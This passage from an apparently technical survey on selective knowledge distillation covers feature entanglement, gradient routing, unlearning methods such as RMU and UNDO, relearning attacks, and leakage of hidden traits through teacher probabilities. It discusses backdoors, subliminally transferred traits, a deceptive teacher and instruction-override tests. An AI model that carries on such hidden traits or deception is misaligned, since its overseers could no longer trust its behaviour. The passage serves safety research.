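Two features can be separable even when the same neurons respond to both, so it is a mistake to infer overlap from shared neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two features lie along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so projecting out one leaves the other intact. Switching off the first neuron would instead remove 36% of the squared length of the first feature and 64% of the second.

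### The minimum-width theorem

Students are often narrower than their teachers, so they have less room for features. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, offer a formula for how many of the teacher's features a student can hold. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a feature is inactive on a given token. A student whose activations have $d_S$ numbers can hold

$$F_S=d_S\,g(\alpha),\qquad g(\alpha)=\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

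The rarer the features, the less often they interfere and the more of them fit. The theorem assumes that the student keeps the most important features first and that the width of its layers is the main bottleneck. If the teacher has $F$ features, ranked by importance $I_i$ and with activations $x_i$, the distillation loss cannot fall below

$$L^*=\sum_{i=F_S+1}^{F} I_i\,\mathbb{E}[x_i^2].$$

A student that is to keep every feature needs a width of at least $F/g(\alpha)$.

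To apply this to a real teacher, Sarkar and Deka trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. At layer 12 they counted 28,665 features, each active on 0.76% of tokens on average. That makes $g$ about 26.9 and the minimum width 1,065. They then distilled the model into five students that kept its 24 layers but differed in width. The geometric part in the table is $L^*$ multiplied by one fitted constant.

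| Student width | Features kept | Features dropped | Geometric part of the loss | Measured loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 25,219 | 0.713 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 21,773 | 0.359 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 14,881 | 0.100 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 7,989 | 0.014 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 1,097 | 0.001 | 0.586 |

Adding a constant of about 0.6 to the geometric part reproduces the measured losses well. Sarkar and Deka attribute the constant to the architecture, but that can't be right for the widest student, which has the same architecture as the teacher. This student would have zero loss if it had the teacher's exact weights, so the 0.586 must come from incomplete training. A loss of zero is also below the theorem's bound at that width, so the bound is an approximation, not a strict limit.

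The formula has other weak points. It works only for sparse features, because the expression goes to infinity at 0, where the paper gives $g(0)=1$. The feature count depends on the autoencoder. Its dictionary had 32,768 entries, most of them in use, so a larger dictionary might well have found more features.

The order in which a student loses features is more useful to a developer than the exact numbers. A narrow student should lose the least important features first, and Sarkar and Deka measure importance as the mean squared activation over general text. A feature that reaches strength 10 on one token in 100,000 has an importance of 0.001. One that reaches strength 1 on one token in a hundred has an importance of 0.01, so the student would drop the rarer feature first, although it is ten times stronger when active. This ranking ignores which features the developer wants, so the student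 could lose a rarely needed safety behaviour as easily as a rarely triggered backdoor.

Common, broad concepts should survive. Sarkar and Deka used probes to test six of them, including whether a text is French, legal or about sport. In the student of width 128, which had lost 88% of the features according to the formula, probe accuracy changed by little more than a point on average, and the largest drop was 2.4 points. They did not check individual features, which matter most for selection, so the predicted order of loss remains untested at that level.

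Size also affects what a student can learn. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained students on either the teacher answers to which they already assigned the highest probability or those to which they assigned the lowest. After five passes through the data, a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 57.6% on a maths test with the high-probability answers and 44.4% with the low-probability ones. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 92.0% and 93.0% respectively. The students also differed in their earlier training, but the results suggest that a small student tends not to learn the behaviour furthest from its own, whether or not that behaviour is wanted.

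### Are trained networks tangled?

Kumar and colleagues make the most general case that behaviours are entangled. Based on the two networks that draw the same skull, they hypothesise that training fractures a concept by building separate mechanisms for it in different contexts. For example, a model might have one way of adding numbers for calculus and another for physics. They also hypothesise that training entangles these fragments with unrelated ones, so that changing hair colour in an image generator might also change the foliage in the background. Varying a weight in the evolved networks changed the underlying concepts of an image much more cleanly than it did in the trained ones.

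Fracture adds a second problem to entanglement for selective distillation, because removing one of the mechanisms behind a behaviour would leave the others working. Some results from language models are consistent with fracture. Joad and colleagues found several refusal directions, and in Che and Li's tests, one direction was far more effective at producing a behaviour than its removal was at eliminating it.

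The direct evidence, though, comes from networks that each learned a single image. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent must produce tangled representations, and they suggest that training with a less fixed objective might avoid them. A language model learns from a wide variety of text, which could make its representations more or less tangled.

The case against superposition has grown quickly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (October 2026) argues that researchers misread its founding examples. The people who first studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, and 99% to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. Versions spanning a 300-fold range in size were also easy to interpret. The smaller ones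 had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds, rather than neurons that combined unrelated concepts.

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which a strict judge might call three jobs.

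In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model state a fact wrongly, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In a follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they steered models with individual neurons about as well as with trained methods.

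Other work supports part of this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model that sends each token through a few of its many MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But the study also found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

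A developer who can interpret each neuron may still have to deal with a great many of them, because even a small share of a large model's neurons can be a large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the count rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

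The two sides are partly answering different questions. A network could be both legible and fractured if it split arithmetic among dozens of neurons, each with a clear job. Shone and Dunlap's finding about facts looks much like that. Legibility also doesn't guarantee that behaviours can be separated. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. Its output is clear, but switching it off to weaken the hacking fact would also weaken the religious one.

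If Cammarata's result on smaller networks holds for language models, a teacher might have separate features for warmth and flattery while a narrow student has one feature for both. No direction in the student would then separate them, even if they are cleanly separated in the teacher. The evidence now makes it likely that developers can understand what they are removing in a large model, but they still have to test what else depends on it.

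### Overlap and dependence

A wanted skill can be damaged because its feature overlaps with an unwanted one, or because the skill uses the unwanted knowledge, as detecting toxic text uses the concept of toxicity. Another network might avoid the overlap by storing the two features at right angles, but it would still need the unwanted knowledge to perform the task.

A developer should therefore try to remove the trait without removing the knowledge behind it. For example, a student can lose the tendency to write insults while keeping the ability to detect them.

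The slanted projection can help distinguish overlap from dependence. Suppose ordinary ablation of a toxicity direction lowers a model's score on detecting unsafe requests by 20 points. If the slanted version, which leaves the known detection direction intact, lowers the score by only 2 points, most of the damage came from overlap. If it still lowers the score by 18 points, detection probably depends on the toxicity information. The inference isn't certain, because detection might also rely on a direction the developer hasn't found.

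### Capability interactions during distillation

A more direct approach is to train a student on one capability and see what happens to the rest. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReAD*, did this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. They considered eight capabilities, including maths, code, tool use and following instructions. For each one they spent a whole budget of training tokens on that capability alone, then tested the student on all eight. The results form a capability transfer matrix,

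$$T_{ij}(B)=s_j\big(S^{(i)}_B\big)-s_j(S_0),$$

where $s_j$ is the score on capability $j$, $S_0$ is the student before distillation, and $S^{(i)}_B$ is the student after $B$ tokens of training on capability $i$. The diagonal entries are the intended gains and the others are side effects.

Side effects appeared at every token budget. They were weak and scattered after 20 million tokens and became more harmful as the budget grew, while the target capability gained less from each additional token. After 150 million tokens, the target capability had risen by an average of 4.79 points and the other capabilities had fallen by an average of 1.57.

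Cheng and colleagues explain the interactions with the same geometry as projection, applied to weights instead of activations. For a small update, the change in capability $j$ approximately equals the dot product of the update and the gradient of that capability's score, $s_j$. Training on maths therefore leaves the code score unchanged only if the maths update is at right angles to the gradient of the code score.

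Their own method, ReAD, redistributes the budget among capabilities at 20 points during training. It estimates which capabilities a task needs, rewards gains on them and penalises losses. The average gain on the target was again 4.79 points, but the average change elsewhere shrank to −0.38. About three quarters of the side effect was therefore avoidable without reducing the gain. This suggests that the interactions are not a fixed consequence of shared representations, although ReAD may reduce the harm partly by including some training on the other capabilities.

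The matrix is strong evidence that capabilities interact in distillation, but it doesn't show why. Overlapping features, functional dependence and forgetting would all produce negative entries. The matrix also covers only capabilities, so a developer concerned with flattery or harm acceptance would have to add rows and columns for them.

### Training for separability

If overlap depends partly on training, different training might reduce it. Li and colleagues began with a small transformer that had to represent twelve features in four dimensions. They defined a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature. When they gave the network more data for an under-represented feature, that feature's entanglement fell sharply towards the average of the others.

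That suggests, counterintuitively, that including more toxic text in pretraining could make toxicity easier to remove. Li and colleagues trained versions of the one-billion-parameter model Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then steered the models away from toxicity at selected attention heads. The table compares a model trained with no 4chan text and one trained with 10%. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher loss on ordinary text means more damage to general ability.

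| Steering | Toxicity, clean data | Loss, clean data | Toxicity, 10% toxic data | Loss, 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and it lost far less general ability. It was also less toxic after DPO, the training on preference pairs described earlier, scoring 27.5 compared with 38.9 for the clean model. When toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity under steering rose again.

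Li and colleagues describe toxicity as less entangled in these models, but they measured cosines only in the small transformer. For Olmo-1B, their evidence is that probes detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately on average and that steering worked better. A stronger representation of toxicity could produce both effects without being more separate from other representations. The strongly steered model also lost more general ability than its clean counterpart, so steering still had side effects.

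A more forceful approach is to decide in advance where a network stores a behaviour. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced masks that block different gradients for different training examples. The developer reserves some weights for the unwanted behaviour, uses the masks so that examples labelled as showing it update only those weights, and deletes the weights after training.

An invented example shows why this can work even when some labels are missing. Suppose a model's tendency to show the behaviour is $w+r$, where $w$ is an ordinary weight and $r$ a reserved one, both starting at zero. The data pushes the sum towards 1, and the developer has labelled 80% of the relevant examples. Labelled examples update only $r$, while unlabelled ones update both weights equally. On average, $w$ therefore grows a fifth as fast as $r$, and training ends at $r=0.83$ and $w=0.17$. Deleting $r$ leaves 17%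 of the behaviour. If the developer had instead filtered out the labelled examples, the remaining 20% would have trained $w$ to 1, given enough steps.

Its successor, selective gradient masking, also confines the target knowledge to designated parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested it by removing one language from a bilingual model and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. It gave a better trade-off between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest than data filtering or earlier forms of gradient routing. Little of the target knowledge in unlabelled examples leaked into the ordinary parameters, and fine-tuning restored the removed knowledge less easily than after conventional unlearning. However, the method needs more computation to reach the same performance.

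*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the evidence to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, matched data filtering in both what it kept and what it removed, and did far better than filtering when only part of the data had labels. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses two adapters in reinforcement learning, one to keep and one to discard. When a detector flags an unintended behaviour, training blocks the update to the adapter that will be kept and doubles the update to the one that will be discarded, so the total update stays about the same size.

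These results are the best evidence that entanglement isn't inevitable, since the same data produced a more separable network when training controlled where in the network each behaviour was learned. None of the experiments involved distillation, but a developer could try the same approach there by routing teacher answers that show an unwanted trait into an adapter, then discarding the adapter. Subliminal traits would be much harder to route, because there is nothing obvious to label.

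### What to measure before choosing a method

The easiest measurement is the cosine between the unwanted direction and the direction for each behaviour the student should keep, taken at every layer of the teacher. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, which gives a baseline. The developer should also compute each direction twice, from separate halves of the examples. If the two versions have a cosine of only 0.7, sampling noise is probably hiding some of the overlap with other directions.

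Cosines cover only the directions the developer has found, so the next step is to ablate the unwanted direction in the teacher and score every wanted behaviour. As a control, the developer also ablates random directions along which the activations vary by a similar amount. Repeating this for several candidate directions gives an internal counterpart to the transfer matrix. If a wanted behaviour gets worse, the slanted projection helps the developer decide whether to look for a cleaner direction or to leave the knowledge in place and change only how the student acts on it.

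The teacher's results may not carry over to a student that merges or drops features. A pilot distillation, scored on the same behaviours, tests whether they do. It should use at least two training budgets, because the side effects in Cheng and colleagues' experiments grew with training and a single short run would understate them. For a narrow student, the developer should also rank the wanted features by importance on the distillation data. If a rare safety behaviour falls near the cut-off, adding examples that use it may help more than any edit to the teacher.

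The choice also depends on whether the developer can label the unwanted behaviour. If they can recognise most examples of it, gradient routing can keep it in separate weights from the start, and the overlap in the teacher matters less. If the behaviour leaves no visible sign in the data, the developer has to rely on a direction found inside the teacher. Ablating that direction and measuring the damage to wanted behaviours then gives the best available estimate of how much damage removal will do.

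## Changing the teacher before the student learns from it

A developer can suppress an unwanted behaviour in the teacher before distillation. For a trait, this can mean ablating its vector before the teacher generates any data, or steering the teacher towards safer answers. For a skill or a body of knowledge, researchers use unlearning, which fine-tunes a model to do badly on one subject while keeping its other abilities. Unlearning alone is easy to undo, but Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that distilling the altered model into a student makes the removal much harder to reverse, provided the student starts from random weights.

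### What a perfect teacher leaves behind

Lee and colleagues began with an ideal case, a teacher that had never learned the unwanted skill. They built one such teacher, which they called the oracle, for each of two settings. In the language setting, they trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and trained its oracle on only the English. In the arithmetic setting, a model with about 300 million parameters learned all four operations, and its oracle was trained without multiplication or division.

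Two students then learned to match each oracle's token probabilities. One started from the full model, which already had the unwanted skill, and the other from random weights. By the end, both students' outputs were almost identical to the oracle's.

The relearning attack fine-tuned each model on the unwanted subject for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic). Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates and used the result from whichever recovered the most skill. The student that started from the full model regained the skill quickly, while the one that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. The attack is severe enough that even the arithmetic oracle reached about 50% on the operations it had never seen, according to a companion post, *distillation robustifies unlearning*.

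This matters for ordinary distillation because the student is often a pretrained model. If its pretraining covered the unwanted subject, even a perfect teacher will only train it to keep that knowledge out of its outputs.

### Three ways to suppress a skill

Developers rarely have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model altered by unlearning. They tried three methods, each using a forget set of unwanted examples and a retain set of wanted ones.

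Gradient difference (GradDiff) raises the next-token loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. Maximising entropy (MaxEnt) trains the model to give every token equal probability on the forget set. In the language setting, MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 and the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would produce a loss of 12.45, so the model's predictions on Korean were close to random guesses.

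The third method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), is the only one that acts on internal representations. In simplified form, its loss at a chosen layer is

$$L=\lVert h(x_f)-c\,u\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert h(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\rVert^2.$$

$x_f$ is forget text, $x_r$ is retain text, $h$ is the activation in the model under training, and $h_0$ is the activation in the original model. The first term pushes activations on forget text towards a random direction $u$, scaled by $c$, so that later layers receive nothing useful. The second term keeps activations on retain text near their original values, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

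The table gives accuracy in the arithmetic setting for several learning rates.

| Method | Addition and subtraction (keep) | Multiplication and division (drop) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| GradDiff, one of its better settings | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| MaxEnt, gentler | 86.0% | 12.8% |
| MaxEnt, as used for distillation | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| RMU, gentler | 68.0% | 13.8% |
| RMU, as used for distillation | 61.5% | 6.8% |
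| RMU, stronger | 44.3% | 2.5% |

RMU damaged the wanted skill more than MaxEnt did at every level of forgetting. The gap was wider in the language setting, where every RMU run in the sweep damaged English more, and Korean less, than every MaxEnt run.

### Unlearning, then distilling

Lee and colleagues next distilled each altered model into a randomly initialised student of the same size. The student trained on the same text as the original model, including a great deal of Korean, and learned to match the teacher's probabilities by minimising the forward KL divergence. A MaxEnt teacher's targets on the Korean text were close to uniform, so they gave the student almost no information about which word should come next.

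In all six combinations of method and setting, the distilled student relearned the skill more slowly than the altered teacher did. Some students came close to a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. RMU in arithmetic gave the weakest result, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its poor starting trade-off.

Compared with filtering, this approach mainly saves on labeling. Filtering requires a developer to classify all the pretraining data, whereas the unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01% of it, and the distillation that followed needed none.

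### UNDO: damaging the weights and repairing them

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training a model. Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO) is a cheaper variant in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the altered teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

$N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to erase, and $\beta$ scales the noise. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the student is fully random. The table shows the calculation for two invented weights with $\beta=0.1$.

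| Teacher's weight | Noise | Student's weight, α = 0.2 | Student's weight, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.0408 | 0.0224 |
| −0.005 | 0.060 | −0.0028 | 0.0016 |

At 0.2, the large weight shrinks by about a fifth and the small one keeps its sign. At 0.6, the large weight shrinks by more than half and the small one changes sign. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights, so the method can also work without noise.

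Distillation then repairs the student until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skills, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale from 0, for a model given only unlearning, to 1, for a model trained on filtered data. For example, if loss on Korean after the attack were 4 for the model given only unlearning, 5 for the UNDO model and 6 for the model trained on filtered data, the UNDO model's robustness would be 0.5.

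More damage made the model more robust but also lengthened the repair. In the language setting, the relationship was roughly linear, and even an $\alpha$ of 0.2 helped noticeably. In the arithmetic setting, a meaningful gain required an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of filtered retraining with 60% to 80% of the compute. It was also more robust to 500 steps of relearning than sharpness-aware minimisation and representation noising, two methods designed to resist such attacks.

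UNDO still takes a lot of compute. An unlearning researcher who commented on the companion post had hoped for near-perfect robustness at 1% of pretraining compute, and pointed out that UNDO needs about 30% to get halfway there. The team replied that the exact percentages may not carry over to other developers. They were surprised that full distillation took about as much compute as retraining in their experiments, and suspected that they had undertrained the original models or that a distillation temperature other than 1 would have been faster. A company that already plans to distil a model into a fresh student also needs extra compute only for the unlearning step.

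### The test on weapons knowledge

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about 2 billion parameters. They tried to remove knowledge covered by the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They applied RMU or MaxEnt first, then UNDO with an $\alpha$ of 0.25 and no noise, and attacked the resulting models with several kinds of fine-tuning.

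UNDO slowed relearning for both methods and both subjects, but it also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by an average of 4.88 percentage points. Its trade-off between safety and general ability was therefore about the same as that of the competing methods, without the clear advantage it had in the small models.

The likely reason is a lack of data for the repair. Gemma-2-2B was originally trained on 2 trillion tokens, and Lee and colleagues distilled on 300 million, or 0.015% as many. In the small models, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 had required about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The original Gemma scored 55% on MMLU, while the repaired model scored 49% at an $\alpha$ of 0.25, 37% at 0.35 and 25% at 0.6, which is what guessing would give. The strong results come from models with at most 300 million parameters, and it is unknown whether a company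 with enough data could reproduce them in a large model.

As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a larger-scale repeat of the full procedure. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested only the unlearning step, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They list distillation from a filtered teacher among their next experiments.

### Does internal guidance make a better teacher?

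RMU's poor results are evidence that working on activations does not by itself give a method an advantage. They are weaker evidence about interpretability, because RMU does not involve finding the representation of multiplication. It disrupts activations on any text in the forget set, so the labels determine what it targets, as in MaxEnt. RMU may have an advantage when those labels are poor. On the original WMDP texts, Lee and colleagues found the other methods hard to apply, especially in biology, and MaxEnt became competitive only after they built cleaner question-and-answer data.

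Proud and Fram tested methods that try to locate the knowledge before removing it. One method broke part of Qwen3-1.7B into components and deleted those that represented facts about film directors. This lowered accuracy on those facts from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it started harming neighbouring facts. Untargeted RMU lowered accuracy by about 70 points, but Proud and Fram did not check its side effects after a drop that large. Another method, PISCES, edited Gemma-2-2B using sparse autoencoder features. Its edits resisted relearning better than RMU, but so did several edits that used randomly chosen features, so the benefit may have come from the type of edit rather than the choice of features.

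They also unlearned Perl programming in Qwen3-8B while trying to preserve Python and Bash. When RMU edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps, which made it almost impossible to stop at a chosen level. When it edited a single layer, the share fell more smoothly, and side effects stayed within the limits in all five runs. But the target in those runs was to remove only about half of the skill, and training on eight examples restored at least half of what had been removed.

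Other internally guided methods resist relearning better. *RepSelect* (2026) compares methods by how far they lower the probability of unwanted answers after an attack, and its own method's reduction was 4 to 40 times the best competitor's in 15 combinations of model and dataset. The ratios are this large partly because the competitors achieved so little. On one dataset, RepSelect lowered the probability of each token by only 13%, though this compounds over a long answer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that most methods fail because they separate wanted from unwanted text mainly along the dominant components of the activations. Relearning easily reverses changes along these components, while changes along minor components largely survive. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), another internally guided method generally slowed the recovery of WMDP knowledge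 but did not prevent it.

This kind of robustness matters less when distilling into a fresh student, because the student never receives the teacher's weights. A fragile edit is good enough if the teacher no longer shows the skill in its outputs and keeps its other abilities. By that standard, MaxEnt was the better choice in Lee and colleagues' experiments, and internal guidance has not yet shown an advantage over it. Robust edits are more useful to a developer who can't afford to train a fresh student.

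Better localisation could still reduce the compute needed for the damage in UNDO. The commenter who criticised how much compute UNDO uses expected that noise aimed at the right weights would need far less, and the team agreed. But someone would first have to find those weights, and Proud and Fram's results suggest that current methods can't do so reliably.

### Leaks through the teacher's probabilities

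A teacher can pass on a skill it no longer shows. In one of the team's experiments, a small model trained on children's stories unlearned how to tell stories involving trees. The team then distilled its probabilities into a new student, which quickly relearned the skill.

Filtering the distillation data instead of altering the teacher can fail in the same way. In a preliminary test on children's stories, the team removed the unwanted text but kept the original teacher, and the student still did well on the unwanted subject. The same approach worked for English and Korean, where the two kinds of text have little in common. The companion post illustrates the problem with a company that has two data centres, one of them secret. The developer deletes every sentence that mentions the secret site but keeps one that gives the public location. After the words "The company's data centre is in", the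 teacher also gives a high probability to the secret location, so a student that learns from the teacher's probabilities learns both.

Such leaks can even include memorised labels. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) trained teachers on random inputs with random labels, so the teachers had no pattern to learn and had to memorise. It then trained students on the teacher's outputs for only part of this data. If the teacher is a linear classifier with 100 weights, its exact logits on 100 independent inputs give 100 equations, enough to solve for every weight. The student then also reproduces the labels the teacher memorised for inputs outside the student's training data.

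Whether unlearning avoids this depends on how it changes the probabilities on ordinary text. The same commenter suspected that RMU acts as a filter, producing noise when text looks harmful and otherwise leaving the outputs unchanged. If so, distilling an RMU teacher would be no better than training a classifier to skip the harmful tokens, and the secret location would still leak. The team expected small differences on harmless text to matter, but nobody had tested this.

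After Proud and Fram made their deepest RMU edits to two Qwen3 models, the models ranked the right completion first for only 47% to 60% of geography facts. But when asked whether each candidate was correct, they still gave the true answer the highest probability of "Yes" for every fact tested. A student distilled on such questions could learn facts that its teacher seems to have lost.

### Why the student's starting weights matter

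A student that starts from random weights does not inherit a teacher's hidden skills, yet in subliminal learning a student does acquire hidden traits. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later essay, Lee explains this apparent conflict by initialisation, saying that traits pass only between models with the same starting weights, so a student with random weights does not acquire them.

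That explains part of it, but a shared base isn't essential, as the transfer between different Pythia models showed. When Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation with full probabilities, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and pairs that shared a base had no consistent advantage.

A second difference is whether the behaviour affects the teacher's outputs. A subliminal trait affects them even when no reader can see it, but a skill left over after thorough unlearning hardly does. Unless a student learns that skill from the outputs, it can only have it by starting with it.

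| Student starts from | Unwanted behaviour in the teacher | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Absent from the outputs | The student lacks the skill and relearns it slowly |
| A model that has the skill | Absent from the outputs | The student hides the skill and relearns it quickly |
| The teacher's base | Active, but not visible in the data | The student often acquires it |
| Another pretrained model | Active, but not visible in the data | Weak transfer through number sequences, often stronger through full probabilities |

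The table has no row for a randomly initialized student whose teacher has an active hidden trait, because no experiment has tested this directly in language models. The nearest evidence is from Tang and colleagues, who used students taken from early in pretraining. Students only 2,000 steps into a run of 143,000 acquired almost none of the preference from fully trained teachers, and the ability to acquire it appeared between steps 2,000 and 4,000. A randomly initialized student might therefore not acquire the trait at first, but it would keep learning from the same teacher well past that point and could still pick up the trait later.

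This weakens one of Lee's more hopeful suggestions, that distilling a deceptive model into a fresh student would be more likely to produce a model that really is what the teacher pretends to be. The suggestion is plausible if the deception doesn't affect the teacher's probabilities, but if it does, the student could inherit the deception.

### Costs and signs of failure

To get the full benefit, a developer needs the teacher's weights, a forget set that isolates the unwanted skill, and enough data and compute to train a student almost from scratch. Starting the student from an existing pretrained model takes far less data and compute, but the student then keeps whatever that model had already learned.

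Prompting a teacher changes it with much less effort. *DUET* (2026) describes a teacher prompted to withhold knowledge and a student that learns to withhold it without the prompt. When users told the models to ignore earlier instructions, the student kept withholding the knowledge more reliably than the teacher, whose suppression weakened badly. Fine-tuning is a harder test, and a student that already had the knowledge would probably recover it.

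The clearest warning sign appears before distillation, when the teacher's wanted skills decline well before the unwanted one is gone. RMU had this effect in arithmetic. Broad averages can hide the damage because it is greatest in subjects close to the unwanted one. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into particular experts of a model and then deletes those experts, which kept scores on three general tests above 91% of the original model's. But the model scored only 59.8% on subjects close to the hazardous biology, about the same as after RMU. A student trained on either teacher would probably inherit this weakness.

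Saving the teacher at lower numerical precision can also undo the edit. Training usually stores weights at 32 bits, but developers often save the finished model at 16, which rounds away very small changes. In Proud and Fram's first Perl runs, the saved copies showed 2.3 to 7.2 times less suppression than the models did during training. Developers should therefore test the exact copy that will act as the teacher, using several question formats and checking its output probabilities as well as its text.

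If a student can't regain the wanted skills during distillation, it has probably been damaged more than the available data can repair, as Gemma was at higher values of $\alpha$. If the student relearns the unwanted skill after distillation much faster than a model trained without it, either the teacher's outputs leaked the skill or too much of the old weights survived. Researchers can distinguish these causes by distilling the same teacher, at small scale, into a student with fully random weights. If that student also relearns the skill quickly, the teacher's outputs leaked it.

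## Training the student to match chosen teacher features

A developer can also leave the teacher unchanged and use feature matching to train the student to reproduce chosen parts of the teacher's computation. This is the most direct way to use internal representations in distillation. Several methods transfer the mechanism they target, but selective distillation also requires that the student not inherit the teacher's other behaviours.

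### From matching layers to matching causes

The idea dates from 2014, when Romero and colleagues trained image classifiers called FitNets. A FitNet was thinner than its teacher, so its activations contained fewer numbers. Romero and colleagues therefore trained a small extra network to predict the teacher's middle-layer activations from the student's. Aguilar and colleagues objected that matching a single layer mainly regularises the student and does not guarantee that it acquires the teacher's knowledge. In their BERT experiments, they trained every student layer to match a teacher layer.

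The order of matching affected the student's score on a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. The student scored 42.1 when it matched all the layers and the outputs at the same time. It scored 46.1 when it matched the lowest layer first, added the higher layers one by one, and learned the outputs last. The same six-layer model scored 44.6 without a teacher.

Layer matching treats everything in a layer as worth copying, including activity that has no influence on the output. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, instead trained the student to react as the teacher does when someone tampers with its activations. Each training step uses an interchange intervention:

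1. Take two texts, a source and a base, and pair a set of activations in the student with a set in the teacher.
2. Run both models on the source and record the paired activations.
3. Run both models on the base, but overwrite the paired activations with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the two models' output probabilities, and update the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Suppose a teacher and a student both add three numbers. The source is 2 + 3 + 4 and the base is 1 + 5 + 6. The teacher's chosen activation holds the sum of the first two numbers, which is 5 on the source. Copying that value into the base run makes the teacher output 5 + 6 = 11. The student's paired activation holds the sum of the last two numbers, which is 7 on the source, so the same intervention makes the student output 1 + 7 = 8. Both models add correctly without the intervention, so a loss comparing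 their outputs on ordinary inputs is zero. Training the student to match the teacher's output under the intervention pushes it towards computing the same intermediate sum.

Wu and colleagues added this loss to the usual ones when distilling BERT into six layers. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 15.7 to 13.6, and the average score on a set of language-understanding tasks rose from 75.8 to 76.7. Pairing all the layers lowered perplexity more than pairing only one or two. The researchers drew the sources and bases at random, so the loss did not favour any particular behaviour. A developer could instead choose sources and bases that differ in one behaviour, such as a request the teacher refuses and a similar one it answers.

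### Comparing activations across models

An interchange intervention compares the two models' outputs, where a token means the same thing in both. Comparing activations directly is harder because the student's vectors often have fewer entries than the teacher's. Even when the lengths match, the third entry in one model's vector has no particular relation to the third entry in the other's, because many internal arrangements give the same outputs.

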